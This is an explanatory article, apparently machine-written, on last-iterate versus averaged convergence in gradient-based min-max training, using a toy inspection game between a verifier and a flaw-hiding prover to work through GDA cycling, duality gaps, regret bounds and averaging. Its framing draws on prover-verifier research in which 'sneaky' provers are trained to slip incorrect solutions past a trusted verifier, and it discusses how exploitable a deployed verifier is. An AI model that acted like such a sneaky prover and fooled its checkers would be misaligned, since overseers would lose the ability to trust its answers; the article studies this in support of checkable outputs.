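# Last-Iterate and Averaged Convergence in Gradient-Based Min-Max Training

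## What does it mean for min-max training to converge?

Min-max training is a method in machine learning that trains two models against each other on a single objective, which one model pushes down while the other pushes it up. The underlying problem is older than neural networks and belongs to game theory and optimisation. One player picks x to make a number f(x, y) small, and an opponent picks y to make the same number large:

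min over x, max over y, of f(x, y)

x and y can be anything the players control, such as a single probability, a list of probabilities, or the millions of weights in a neural network. The game is called zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. Training converges if the players approach a pair of choices where neither could do better by changing only its own choice. But "approach" has more than one meaning, and a training method can converge in one sense but not another.

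Many machine-learning researchers took up the problem because of generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN has a generator, a network that turns random noise into, for example, an image, and a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, in the hope that at equilibrium nobody can tell its images from real ones. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) called GANs "very finicky to train" and connected this to game theorists' earlier finding that two players who learn against each other often oscillate and never settle.

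More recent work uses a related set-up to make the answers of AI systems easier to check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a powerful but untrusted prover sends a message supporting an answer, and a weaker but trusted verifier reads the message and decides. The verifier's loss is small when it gives high probability to the correct answer. The prover's loss is small when the verifier gives high probability to the answer the prover must defend, right or wrong. Each network takes gradient steps on its own loss. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models by repeatedly training three kinds of model: small verifiers that predict whether a solution is correct, "helpful" provers that write correct solutions the verifier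 accepts, and "sneaky" provers that write incorrect solutions to fool it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover into a solver, which aims only at correctness, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's answer in a checkable form.

The prover and verifier are opponents only when the prover is defending a wrong answer, because both gain when the verifier accepts a right one. Most of the convergence theory concerns the case where they are opponents.

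### Equilibrium

An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (x⋆, y⋆) that satisfies

f(x⋆, y) ≤ f(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ f(x, y⋆) for every x and y.

The left-hand inequality means that the maximiser cannot raise f by leaving y⋆ while the minimiser stays at x⋆. The right-hand inequality means that the minimiser cannot lower f by leaving x⋆ while the maximiser stays at y⋆. The value of the game is f(x⋆, y⋆).

Some games have no such pair. The standard condition that guarantees one is that f is convex-concave, meaning that f curves upwards (or is flat) in x for any fixed y, like a bowl, and curves downwards (or is flat) in y for any fixed x, like a dome. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan et al., 2020) states the classical result for this class, von Neumann's minimax theorem. If both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, then the min-max of f equals its max-min.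 A player who has to commit first therefore does no worse than if it moved second, provided it chooses well.

A bilinear game is one whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is held fixed. Bilinear games are convex-concave, but only barely, because linear functions have no curvature. This makes them difficult for gradient methods, and *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) uses bilinear functions as hard cases to prove limits on what algorithms can do.

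Min-max problems over neural network weights are usually not convex-concave. The GAN game converges to its equilibrium if each player can adjust its input-output function directly, but *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that real training adjusts the weights of deep networks, where the convexity that the proof requires is missing.

### The inspection example

In a toy example, a verifier has time to check one of two places, A or B, and a prover hides a flaw in one of them. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

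A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as "always check A". No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game. If the verifier always checks A, the prover hides the flaw in B. The verifier then switches to B, and the prover moves the flaw back to A. Either player also loses by announcing a pure strategy first, since the verifier would then catch nothing and the prover would be caught every time.

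Mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over pure ones, fix this. Let the verifier check A with probability p and let the prover put the flaw in A with probability q. The verifier catches the flaw when both pick A or both pick B, so the probability of a catch is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If p is above 1/2, the prover can put the flaw in B every time, and the verifier catches it with probability 1 − p, which is less than half. If p is below 1/2, the prover can put it in A every time, and the verifier catches it with probability p, again less than half. At p = 1/2, the verifier catches the flaw with probability 1/2 whatever the prover does. Similarly, if q is not 1/2, the verifier can always check the likelier place and catch more than half of the flaws. So the equilibrium is p = q = 1/2, and the value of the game is 1/2.

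At p = 1/2 the prover is indifferent among all values of q. The prover keeps q at 1/2 only because the verifier would exploit any other value. Each player's incentive to move depends entirely on the other's position, which causes most of the trouble with gradient training.

It helps to measure both probabilities from the equilibrium. Set x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, so that each lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Then pq = xy + x/2 + y/2 + 1/4 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = xy − x/2 − y/2 + 1/4, and the payoff is

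1/2 + 2xy.

The constant has no effect on the gradients and the factor of 2 only rescales them, so the payoff reduces to xy, the standard bilinear example in this literature, whose equilibrium is at (0, 0). The verifier controls x and tries to maximize the payoff, so the roles of x and y are swapped relative to the general form above.

### Gradient descent-ascent

The obvious way to train two players is for each to follow its own gradient. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) does this with a step size η. In the simultaneous form both players move at once, using the same old pair:

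xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · ∂f/∂x (xₜ, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η · ∂f/∂y (xₜ, yₜ)

In the alternating form the second player waits and responds to the first player's new position:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · ∂f/∂x (xₜ, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η · ∂f/∂y (xₜ₊₁, yₜ)

If the strategies must stay within limits, as probabilities do, the algorithm moves any point that falls outside them back to the nearest allowed point.

In the inspection example the verifier ascends and the prover descends, so the simultaneous update is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2ηyₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 2ηxₜ. With η = 0.1, one simultaneous step from p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 (x = 0.4 and y = 0.2) gives p = 0.94 and q = 0.62. If the verifier goes first and the prover responds to the new p, q drops slightly further, to 0.612. In both cases the verifier moves away from the equilibrium, because the prover currently favours A and the verifier increases its payoff by checking A more often.

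Although 0.62 and 0.612 are close, the simultaneous and alternating forms behave differently over many steps, and neither reaches the equilibrium of the one-dimensional game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Practitioners widely use the alternating form for GANs, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes, but much of the optimisation literature studies the simultaneous form. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, still described the theory of alternating methods as limited.

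### Best responses, exploitability and the duality gap

Exploitability measures how far each player's strategy is from equilibrium. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, and a player's exploitability is its equilibrium payoff minus its payoff against a best response. For example, if the verifier plays p = 0.9, the prover's best response is to always use B. The verifier then gets 0.1 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 0.5, so its exploitability is 0.4. In general, the verifier's exploitability in this game is |x| and the prover's is |y|. A pure strategy has exploitability 1/2, the maximum.

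The sum of the two exploitabilities is the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = (max over y′ of f(x, y′)) − (min over x′ of f(x′, y))

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the inspection example it equals |x| + |y|. If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and the pair is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total gap and NashConv are the same sum. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) divides that sum by two and calls the result exploitability.

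When x and y can be any real numbers, the gap of a bilinear game is infinite almost everywhere, because a player can improve its payoff without limit. Golowich and colleagues therefore compute the gap over a bounded region around the equilibrium. Others measure the distance to the equilibrium instead.

Each player's score against its training partner can be a very misleading measure of convergence. If p and q are both 0.9, the verifier catches 82% of flaws, but a prover that switched to B would get 90% of them through. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a worked example in which a measure of distance from equilibrium climbs from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand steps while the score stays at zero.

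Exploitability is harder to obtain than a score. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes it exactly for five games with millions of distinct decision situations. For much larger games, researchers usually train an attacker against the frozen player instead, which gives only a lower bound because a better attacker might exploit the player more.

### Last, averaged and best iterate

An iterate is the pair of strategies after a given training step. Suppose a run of the inspection game keeps cycling through the following four pairs, an idealised version of what GDA does.

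| Step | p | q | Caught against the training partner | Caught against a best response | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An averaged-iterate theorem bounds the gap of the mean of all the strategies so far, shown in the last row. A last-iterate theorem bounds the gap of the pair the players hold when training stops, and a best-iterate theorem bounds the smallest gap at any step. In this run the average has a gap of zero, while the last and best iterates have a gap of 0.4 however long the run continues.

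*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) ranks the guarantees for individual iterates from strongest to weakest as last-iterate, random-iterate (the expected gap at a randomly chosen step), and best-iterate convergence. Formally, each guarantee means that for some constant c and every number of steps T, the relevant gap is at most c times a shrinking function of T. At a rate of O(1/T), taking ten times as many steps cuts the bound to a tenth, while at O(1/√T) the same improvement takes a hundred times as many. Some bounds use one constant for all games of a given size, while others use a constant that depends on the particular game and can be enormous.

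The words "every T" matter because a guarantee for the final step alone is easy to get. As Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, one can spend T − 1 steps running any method whose average converges, then play that average at step T. They reserve the term last-iterate convergence for methods whose guarantee holds at whatever step one stops.

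A deployed verifier has one set of weights, normally the latest from training. In the table, stopping at step 4 yields a verifier that no prover can exploit, but stopping at step 3 yields one that misses 90% of the flaws once a prover has adapted to it. The score against the training partner is 50% at both steps, so the training log doesn't show the difference. A best-iterate guarantee helps only somewhat, because it establishes that a good checkpoint exists without identifying it, and finding it could require training a new attacker against every checkpoint.

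Deploying the average would solve the problem, and in the inspection game this is possible because the verifier's whole strategy is a single number. For neural networks it is much less clear what to average. Daskalakis and colleagues called averaging the weights "prohibitive", in particular because the game between two deep networks is not convex-concave. However, Golowich and colleagues remark that the last iterates of GAN training typically perform reasonably well in practice. This is somewhat reassuring for generators, which usually face no opponent after training. A deployed verifier may still meet provers that adapt to it, so the relevant measure there is the exploitability of its final weights.

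## Why does gradient descent-ascent circle the equilibrium?

In the inspection example, each player's gradient depends only on the opponent's position, and by the time the player has moved, the opponent has too. The game f(x, y) = xy, where the minimiser controls x and the maximiser controls y, isolates this effect and can be solved by hand.

### The simultaneous update on f = xy

The derivative of xy with respect to x is y, and the derivative with respect to y is x. With step size η, simultaneous GDA is

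xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ

Each step multiplies the pair (x, y) by the same matrix, which has the rows (1, −η) and (η, 1). The eigenvalues of a matrix determine what happens when one applies it over and over. For this matrix they solve (1 − λ)² + η² = 0, so

λ = 1 ± iη.

A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the matrix rotates the plane and also stretches or shrinks it. The modulus of the eigenvalues, √(1 + η²), is the stretch per step, and their angle, arctan η, is the rotation per step. Direct expansion gives the same answer without complex numbers, because the cross terms cancel:

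xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

The distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) thus grows by the factor √(1 + η²) at every step, from every starting point except the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 the factor is only about 1.005, but it compounds to 1.6 over 100 steps and to 145 over 1,000. Each step turns the pair by 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the pair 37% farther from the equilibrium.

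A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. For small η, a full turn takes about 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about e^(πη). At η = 0.01, a turn takes about 628 steps and leaves the players about 3% further out.

Bilinear games with many variables behave the same way. Such a game has the form xᵀBy for a matrix B. The singular value decomposition of B rotates each player's coordinates so that the game splits into separate copies of the xy game, each scaled by a singular value σ of B. In each copy, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²σ²) per step, so the copy with the largest σ dominates the divergence. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) proved this growth for simultaneous updates in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* and showed that ordinary positive momentum does not stop it.

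Some very simple GANs are bilinear games of this kind. Daskalakis and colleagues considered a generator that shifts random noise by a vector θ to match data with an unknown mean v, against a linear discriminator with weights w. The expected loss is the inner product of w with v − θ, and the only equilibrium is θ = v and w = 0. In their simulations, gradient descent cycled around this point whatever the step size. Adding a gradient penalty, adding Nesterov momentum, or training the discriminator several times per generator step narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

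### Why the field rotates

It helps to let the step size shrink towards zero, so that the jumps become a smooth motion:

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The velocity (−y, x) is always at right angles to the position (x, y), so the players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium. The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, and the path is a circle. Discrete GDA instead takes a straight step of length ηr along the tangent, where r is the current distance from the equilibrium, and by Pythagoras it lands at distance r√(1 + η²). *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) uses this picture to explain why simultaneous GDA spirals outwards.

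For other games, the corresponding object is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the players' gradients. Let v = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so that a GDA step subtracts ηv, and let J be the Jacobian of v. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) connects the symmetric part to games in which the players in effect descend one shared function, and the antisymmetric part to "Hamiltonian" games, which conserve a quantity as a frictionless mechanical system conserves energy. In a Hamiltonian game, the motion is at right angles to the gradient of the conserved quantity (*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, 2018). For f = xy, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so it has no symmetric part, and the conserved quantity is (x² + y²)/2.

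### Taking turns

In alternating GDA the second player responds to the first player's new position:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁

Substituting the first line into the second gives a matrix with rows (1, −η) and (η, 1 − η²). Each step multiplies the area of a set of starting points by the determinant of the update matrix. The determinant is 1 for alternating GDA, which therefore preserves area, and 1 + η² for simultaneous GDA, which increases it.

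Alternating GDA also keeps the quantity

x² + y² − ηxy

exactly constant. To see this, substitute yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁ into the new value of the expression, which reduces it to xₜ₊₁² + yₜ² + ηxₜ₊₁yₜ. Substituting xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ then gives xₜ² + yₜ² − ηxₜyₜ, the old value. For η below 2 the points with a given value of this expression form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players stay on that ellipse forever, so they neither converge nor diverge. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is close to a circle, and the distance to the equilibrium varies by about 5% over a turn.

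Bailey and colleagues proved the general version for unconstrained bilinear games where the players may use different step sizes η₁ and η₂. In their version the maximiser moves first, which flips the sign of the last term. If √(η₁η₂) is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, the strategies stay within fixed bounds and at least a minimum distance from the equilibrium, and almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. Physicists use the same turn-taking scheme, called leapfrog or Verlet integration, to simulate planetary orbits because it approximately preserves energy over very long runs.

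Alternating play also has finite regret, where regret is the total extra payoff a player could have gained by using one fixed strategy throughout. Bailey and colleagues derived this from the fact that the payoff a player collects between two of its own updates equals the change in the squared length of its strategy, divided by η. The player's total payoff over a run therefore depends only on its first and last strategies. Its regret against any fixed strategy is at most the squared distance from that strategy to its starting point, divided by η, no matter how the opponent plays. An algorithm can therefore have finite regret and still never converge, because regret measures accumulated payoff, not the final position.

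### What happens to the verifier

The payoff in the inspection example is 1/2 + 2xy, so a learning rate of 0.05 gives an effective step of 0.1. Suppose both players start slightly away from the equilibrium, at p = q = 0.6, where p is the probability that the verifier checks A and q is the probability that the prover hides the flaw there. Then x = y = 0.1, and the distance from the equilibrium is 0.14. The table shows the game under both forms of GDA, with the verifier moving first in the alternating form.

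| Step | Simultaneous: p | q | Caught against the training partner | Duality gap | Alternating: p | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 47% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 53% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 150 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 72% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
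| 290 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 59% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Under simultaneous updates, the distance reaches 0.5, the edge of the allowed range, after about 250 steps. At step 259 the verifier always checks A, and 30 steps later it always checks B. If the algorithm moves any out-of-range probability back to the nearest allowed value after each step, the verifier keeps swinging between these extremes with a period of roughly 64 steps. A prover that knew the verifier's strategy could get 60% of its flaws through before training, and all of them at either extreme.

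Under alternating updates, p stays between about 0.35 and 0.65 for as long as training continues. This is much safer, but the verifier is no better overall at step 10,000 than at step 0. In both columns, p happens to pass very close to 1/2 at step 150.

### Other learning rules and larger games

These results extend beyond gradient steps and two-action games. Follow-the-regularised-leader is a family of learning rules in which a player adds up what each action would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, called the regulariser, which discourages extreme strategies. A squared penalty gives a version of gradient descent, and an entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights (MWU), which rescales each action's probability according to its recent payoff.

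Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied the whole family in continuous time in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). They assumed a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, where both players use every action with positive probability, as in the inspection example. Almost every run then returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The proof tracks each action's accumulated payoff. An action's payoff doesn't depend on the player's own mix, so the motion of these totals preserves volume. A function that generalises x² + y² also stays constant, which keeps the differences between a player's totals bounded. By Poincaré's theorem, if a motion preserves volume and its paths are bounded, almost every path keeps returning close to its start.

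The result holds even if the two players use different regularisers, and it extends to networks of players in which each linked pair plays a zero-sum game. It changes when no interior equilibrium exists. Suppose the prover in the inspection example gets a third hiding place, C, where an automatic scan always finds the flaw. The probability of C shrinks to zero, while the players keep cycling over A and B. With strongly convex regularisers, the players approach the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria, then keep moving around in it forever. Convergence is possible only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues call "a fairly restrictive requirement".

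Real algorithms take discrete steps, and the cycles then turn into outward drift. For MWU in the inspection example, the conserved quantity in continuous time is

−½ ln(4p(1 − p)) − ½ ln(4q(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the current strategies from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. From p = q = 0.6, continuous-time MWU would keep p between 0.36 and 0.64. Discrete MWU takes tangent steps on a convex function of the accumulated payoffs, so each step raises this quantity, just as a tangent step leaves a circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the general result for games with interior equilibria: MWU moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability close to zero. Their argument also covers players with different or decreasing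 step sizes, other regularisers, and networks of players.

These results describe the mixed strategies, but the outcome is at least as extreme if players also learn from sampled actions, as they would in most practical training. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that play under sampled MWU concentrates around deterministic strategies, even in games such as matching pennies, which has the same structure as the inspection example.

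A sharper result holds for a version of gradient descent that projects the accumulated payoffs instead of projecting after each step. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied two-action games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. For any fixed step size and any start other than the equilibrium, both players mix for only finitely many steps. After that, at least one player uses a pure strategy at every step. The accumulated payoffs move outwards by a roughly constant amount per rotation, and the time a rotation takes is proportional to their distance from the equilibrium, so rotations take longer and longer. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extended the result to symmetric games of the rock-paper-scissors type with more actions, for every positive step size. Once an energy measure exceeds a constant that depends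 on the game, every later strategy lies on the boundary, where at least one action has zero probability.

### Step-size schedules that fail

A natural response is to tune the learning rates. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, showed how little this can achieve. Let the minimiser use step size αₜ and the maximiser βₜ at step t. On every unconstrained bilinear problem xᵀBy with B ≠ 0, GDA fails to converge from arbitrary starting points if the schedule falls into any of these classes:

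- constant, meaning that αₜ and βₜ never change, though they may differ from each other
- non-negative, meaning that αₜ ≥ 0 and βₜ ≥ 0 at every step
- symmetric, meaning that αₜ = βₜ at every step

The argument for f = xy again uses the determinant, which is now 1 + αₜβₜ. If the schedule is non-negative or symmetric, αₜβₜ is never negative, so no step shrinks the area of a set of starting points. That area would have to shrink to zero if every starting point led to the equilibrium, so some don't. For constant step sizes, the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(αβ), and at least one has modulus 1 or more whatever the signs of α and β.

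Nearly everything practitioners try falls in the non-negative class, including decaying learning rates, a faster learning rate for the discriminator than for the generator, and alternating updates, which amount to setting αₜ and βₜ to zero in turn. A schedule outside all three classes must change over time, treat the players differently, and sometimes use negative step sizes. Shugart and Altschuler constructed schedules of this kind that converge.

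### When plain GDA converges

GDA does converge if the game has enough curvature. A function is strongly convex in x if it curves upwards at least as much as a fixed parabola (μ/2)x² does, for some μ > 0, and it is strongly concave in y if it curves downwards at least as much. The simplest example adds such curvature to xy:

f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y².

Each player's update now includes a pull towards zero, whatever the opponent does. The eigenvalues of the simultaneous update become 1 − ημ ± iη, and their modulus is below 1 exactly when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium falls to 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps, while with μ = 0 it grows 145-fold.

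Weak curvature requires small steps, which make convergence slow. At μ = 0.01 the step size 0.1 is too large and the players still diverge. With the best step size for each case, cutting the distance to a tenth takes about 460 steps at μ = 0.1 and about 46,000 at μ = 0.01. This matches the general theory for simultaneous GDA, in which the number of steps to a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ², where κ = L/μ and L bounds how quickly the gradients change. In their comparison of known rates, Shugart and Altschuler report a bound proportional to κ^1.5 for alternating GDA.

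Curvature for one player is sometimes enough to make GDA converge. If f = xy − (μ/2)y², the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part μ/2 for small μ, and GDA converges with a small enough step. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, cite a more general result for games that are strongly concave in one player's variables and have a sufficiently rich linear interaction between the players. For arbitrary smooth games, including those between neural networks, the corresponding condition is local. Gidel and colleagues explain that GDA with small enough steps converges to a stationary point when it starts nearby if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at that point has a positive real part, although in general games GDA can also converge to points that are not equilibria.

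The inspection example has no curvature, and neither does any other game where players choose probabilities over a finite list of actions and the payoff is the expected score. Adding a regulariser can introduce curvature, but it usually moves the equilibrium.

### Why a rotation can look like convergence

In ordinary training, a flat loss curve usually means that the model has stopped improving, but in a min-max game the players may still be circling. Abernethy and colleagues note that the value of the objective does not indicate how close the players are to a min-max solution. In the table above, the verifier's best score against its partner, 72%, comes at the step with the largest duality gap. Early in the run the score stays within a few points of 50%, which is also its value at equilibrium. Later it swings widely, but it completes a cycle every half turn, about 32 steps here, so a log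 that averages over 32 steps would still show a nearly flat line at 50%.

For f = xy, the gradient norm is a better signal because it equals the distance to the equilibrium. If the iterates were rotating, the norm would stay flat or rise.

Small learning rates also hide the rotation, by slowing it down. With an effective step of 0.001, a full turn takes about 6,300 steps. If the verifier is at the furthest point of its swing, its distance from p = 1/2 changes by less than 5% over the next 300 steps, so someone watching only those steps could easily conclude it had settled.

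Decaying learning rates are worse in this respect, because they shrink the movement per step to zero whether or not the players are approaching the equilibrium. With an effective step size of 0.1/√t in the unconstrained game, the players move about a hundredth as far on step 10,000 as on the first step. By then they have circled the equilibrium about three times and are 5% further from it than when they started. The fourth turn takes about 7,000 steps.

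Projecting accumulated payoffs can produce stretches in which a strategy doesn't change, even at a constant learning rate. Once the total for A is far ahead of the total for B, the verifier checks only A until the prover's switch to B has erased that lead. These stretches get longer with each rotation, so a run that stops during one leaves a verifier that always checks A and whose strategy hasn't changed for a long time.

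## Why does the average converge, and what kind of object is it?

A verifier that swings between always checking A and always checking B spends about as many steps on one side of 1/2 as on the other, so the mean of its strategies stays close to 1/2. The same cancellation happens in every convex-concave game where both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if the path is not a circle, and the proof is short.

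### From regret to the averaged strategies

Suppose the players have used the pairs (xₜ, yₜ) for t = 1 to T. Each player's regret is, as before, the extra payoff that the best fixed strategy would have earned it against the same opponents. For the minimiser it is

R₁ = Σ f(xₜ, yₜ) − min over x of Σ f(x, yₜ)

and for the maximiser it is

R₂ = max over y of Σ f(xₜ, y) − Σ f(xₜ, yₜ)

When we add the two, the actual payoffs cancel. Dividing by T leaves

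(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over y of (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, y) − min over x of (1/T) Σ f(x, yₜ).

Now let x̄ and ȳ be the averaged strategies. The next step is the one that needs convexity. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Since f is convex in x, f(x̄, y) ≤ (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, y) for every y, and since f is concave in y, f(x, ȳ) ≥ (1/T) Σ f(x, yₜ) for every x. Putting the averaged strategies into the right-hand side can therefore only lower the first term and raise the second, so

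gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/T.

In a bilinear game both inequalities are equalities, so the gap of the average is exactly the summed regret divided by T. Nothing in the argument is specific to the last pair. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that under no-regret learning in matrix games, the average payoff tends to the value of the game, and the averaged strategies tend to the equilibrium if it is unique.

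It remains to bound the regret of gradient steps. Let D be the diameter of the set of allowed strategies, G the largest gradient norm, and gₜ the minimiser's gradient at step t. For any fixed strategy u, one projected step satisfies

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

Convexity enters here a second time, because it makes the inner product at least f(xₜ, yₜ) − f(u, yₜ), the minimiser's regret at that step. Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate distances and gives

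R₁ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

with the same bound for the maximiser. In the inspection example D = 1 and G = 1. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, each player's regret is at most 100, so the gap of the average is at most 0.02, and the averaged verifier catches at least 48% of flaws whatever the prover does. The verifier held at step 10,000 may be checking the same place nearly every time.

The bound on the average gap has a part D²/(ηT), which shrinks with training, and a part ηG², which doesn't. A fixed step size therefore guarantees only that the average reaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, while a step size of order 1/√T makes both parts of order 1/√T. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* proves a bound of the same form for noisy gradients, with the variance of the noise added to G², and shows that a step size decaying as 1/√t worsens the rate by only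 a logarithmic factor.

### The condition that often goes missing

Daskalakis and colleagues state that the average of GDA converges when the loss is convex-concave, the strategies come from a bounded convex set, and the step size is of order 1/√T. People often omit these conditions when they summarize the result. Shugart and Altschuler express the second condition as uniformly bounded subgradients. This rules out the unconstrained game f = xy, because its gradients grow with the distance from the equilibrium and simultaneous GDA keeps increasing that distance.

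The average in this game has a closed form. Write the pair as a complex number zₜ = xₜ + iyₜ. The simultaneous update then becomes multiplication by a constant, zₜ₊₁ = (1 + iη)zₜ, and the average of the first T iterates is a geometric sum:

z̄ = z₀ · ((1 + iη)^T − 1) / (iηT)

The modulus of (1 + iη)^T is (1 + η²)^(T/2). At a fixed step size, the numerator grows exponentially and the denominator only linearly, so the average diverges too. *A Variational Inequality Perspective* proves this rate. The table gives distances from the equilibrium for η = 0.1, as multiples of the starting distance.

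| Steps T | Last iterate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 21,000 | 105 |

The average improves for roughly 2/η² steps, which is 200 here, and then deteriorates without limit.

With η = 1/√T, the modulus of (1 + iη)^T is (1 + 1/T)^(T/2), which lies between √2 and √e ≈ 1.65. The numerator then has modulus between 0.41 and 2.65, and the denominator is √T. The average's distance is therefore between 0.41/√T and 2.65/√T times the starting distance, which is exactly of order 1/√T. For T = 10,000, the average is at about 0.9% of the starting distance, although the last iterate is 1.65 times as far out as at the start. Because the step size depends on T, the trainer has to fix T in advance. If the same run continues to 100,000 steps with the step size still at 0.01, the average moves back out to 15% of the starting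 distance.

Alternating GDA avoids the problem, and a second identity explains why. Since each step changes x by −ηy, the y values add up to the total change in x divided by −η, so

mean of y = (x at the start − x at the end) / (ηT).

The same holds for x with the roles exchanged. Alternating updates keep (x, y) on an ellipse, so the numerator stays bounded and the average converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T for any fixed η below 2. Under simultaneous updates the identity for y still holds, but the final x diverges exponentially.

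Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the inspection example satisfies the boundedness condition. Bailey and colleagues cite a stronger result for bounded two-action games. In these games, regret grows only as √T at any fixed step size, so the average converges without tuning the step size.

### Three things called averaging

For neural networks, "the average of the verifiers from training" can mean three different objects:

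- A mixture, which keeps the past models and draws one at random each time it is needed.
- An output average, which runs several past models on the same input and averages the probabilities they predict.
- A weight average, which is one network whose parameters are the mean of the past models' parameters.

The verifiers "always A" and "always B" each catch no flaws on their own against a prover that adapts. An even mixture of the two catches half of the flaws, which is optimal, as long as the prover doesn't know which one it will face.

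To see what weight averaging does, suppose the verifier is a network with one weight w, and it checks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 10 it almost always checks A, and at w = −6 it almost always checks B.

| Verifier | Probability of checking A | Caught against the best prover |
|---|---|---|
| w = 10 | 99.995% | under 0.01% |
| w = −6 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Even mixture | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Average of the two outputs | 50.1% | 49.9% |
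| Weight average, w = 2 | 88% | 12% |

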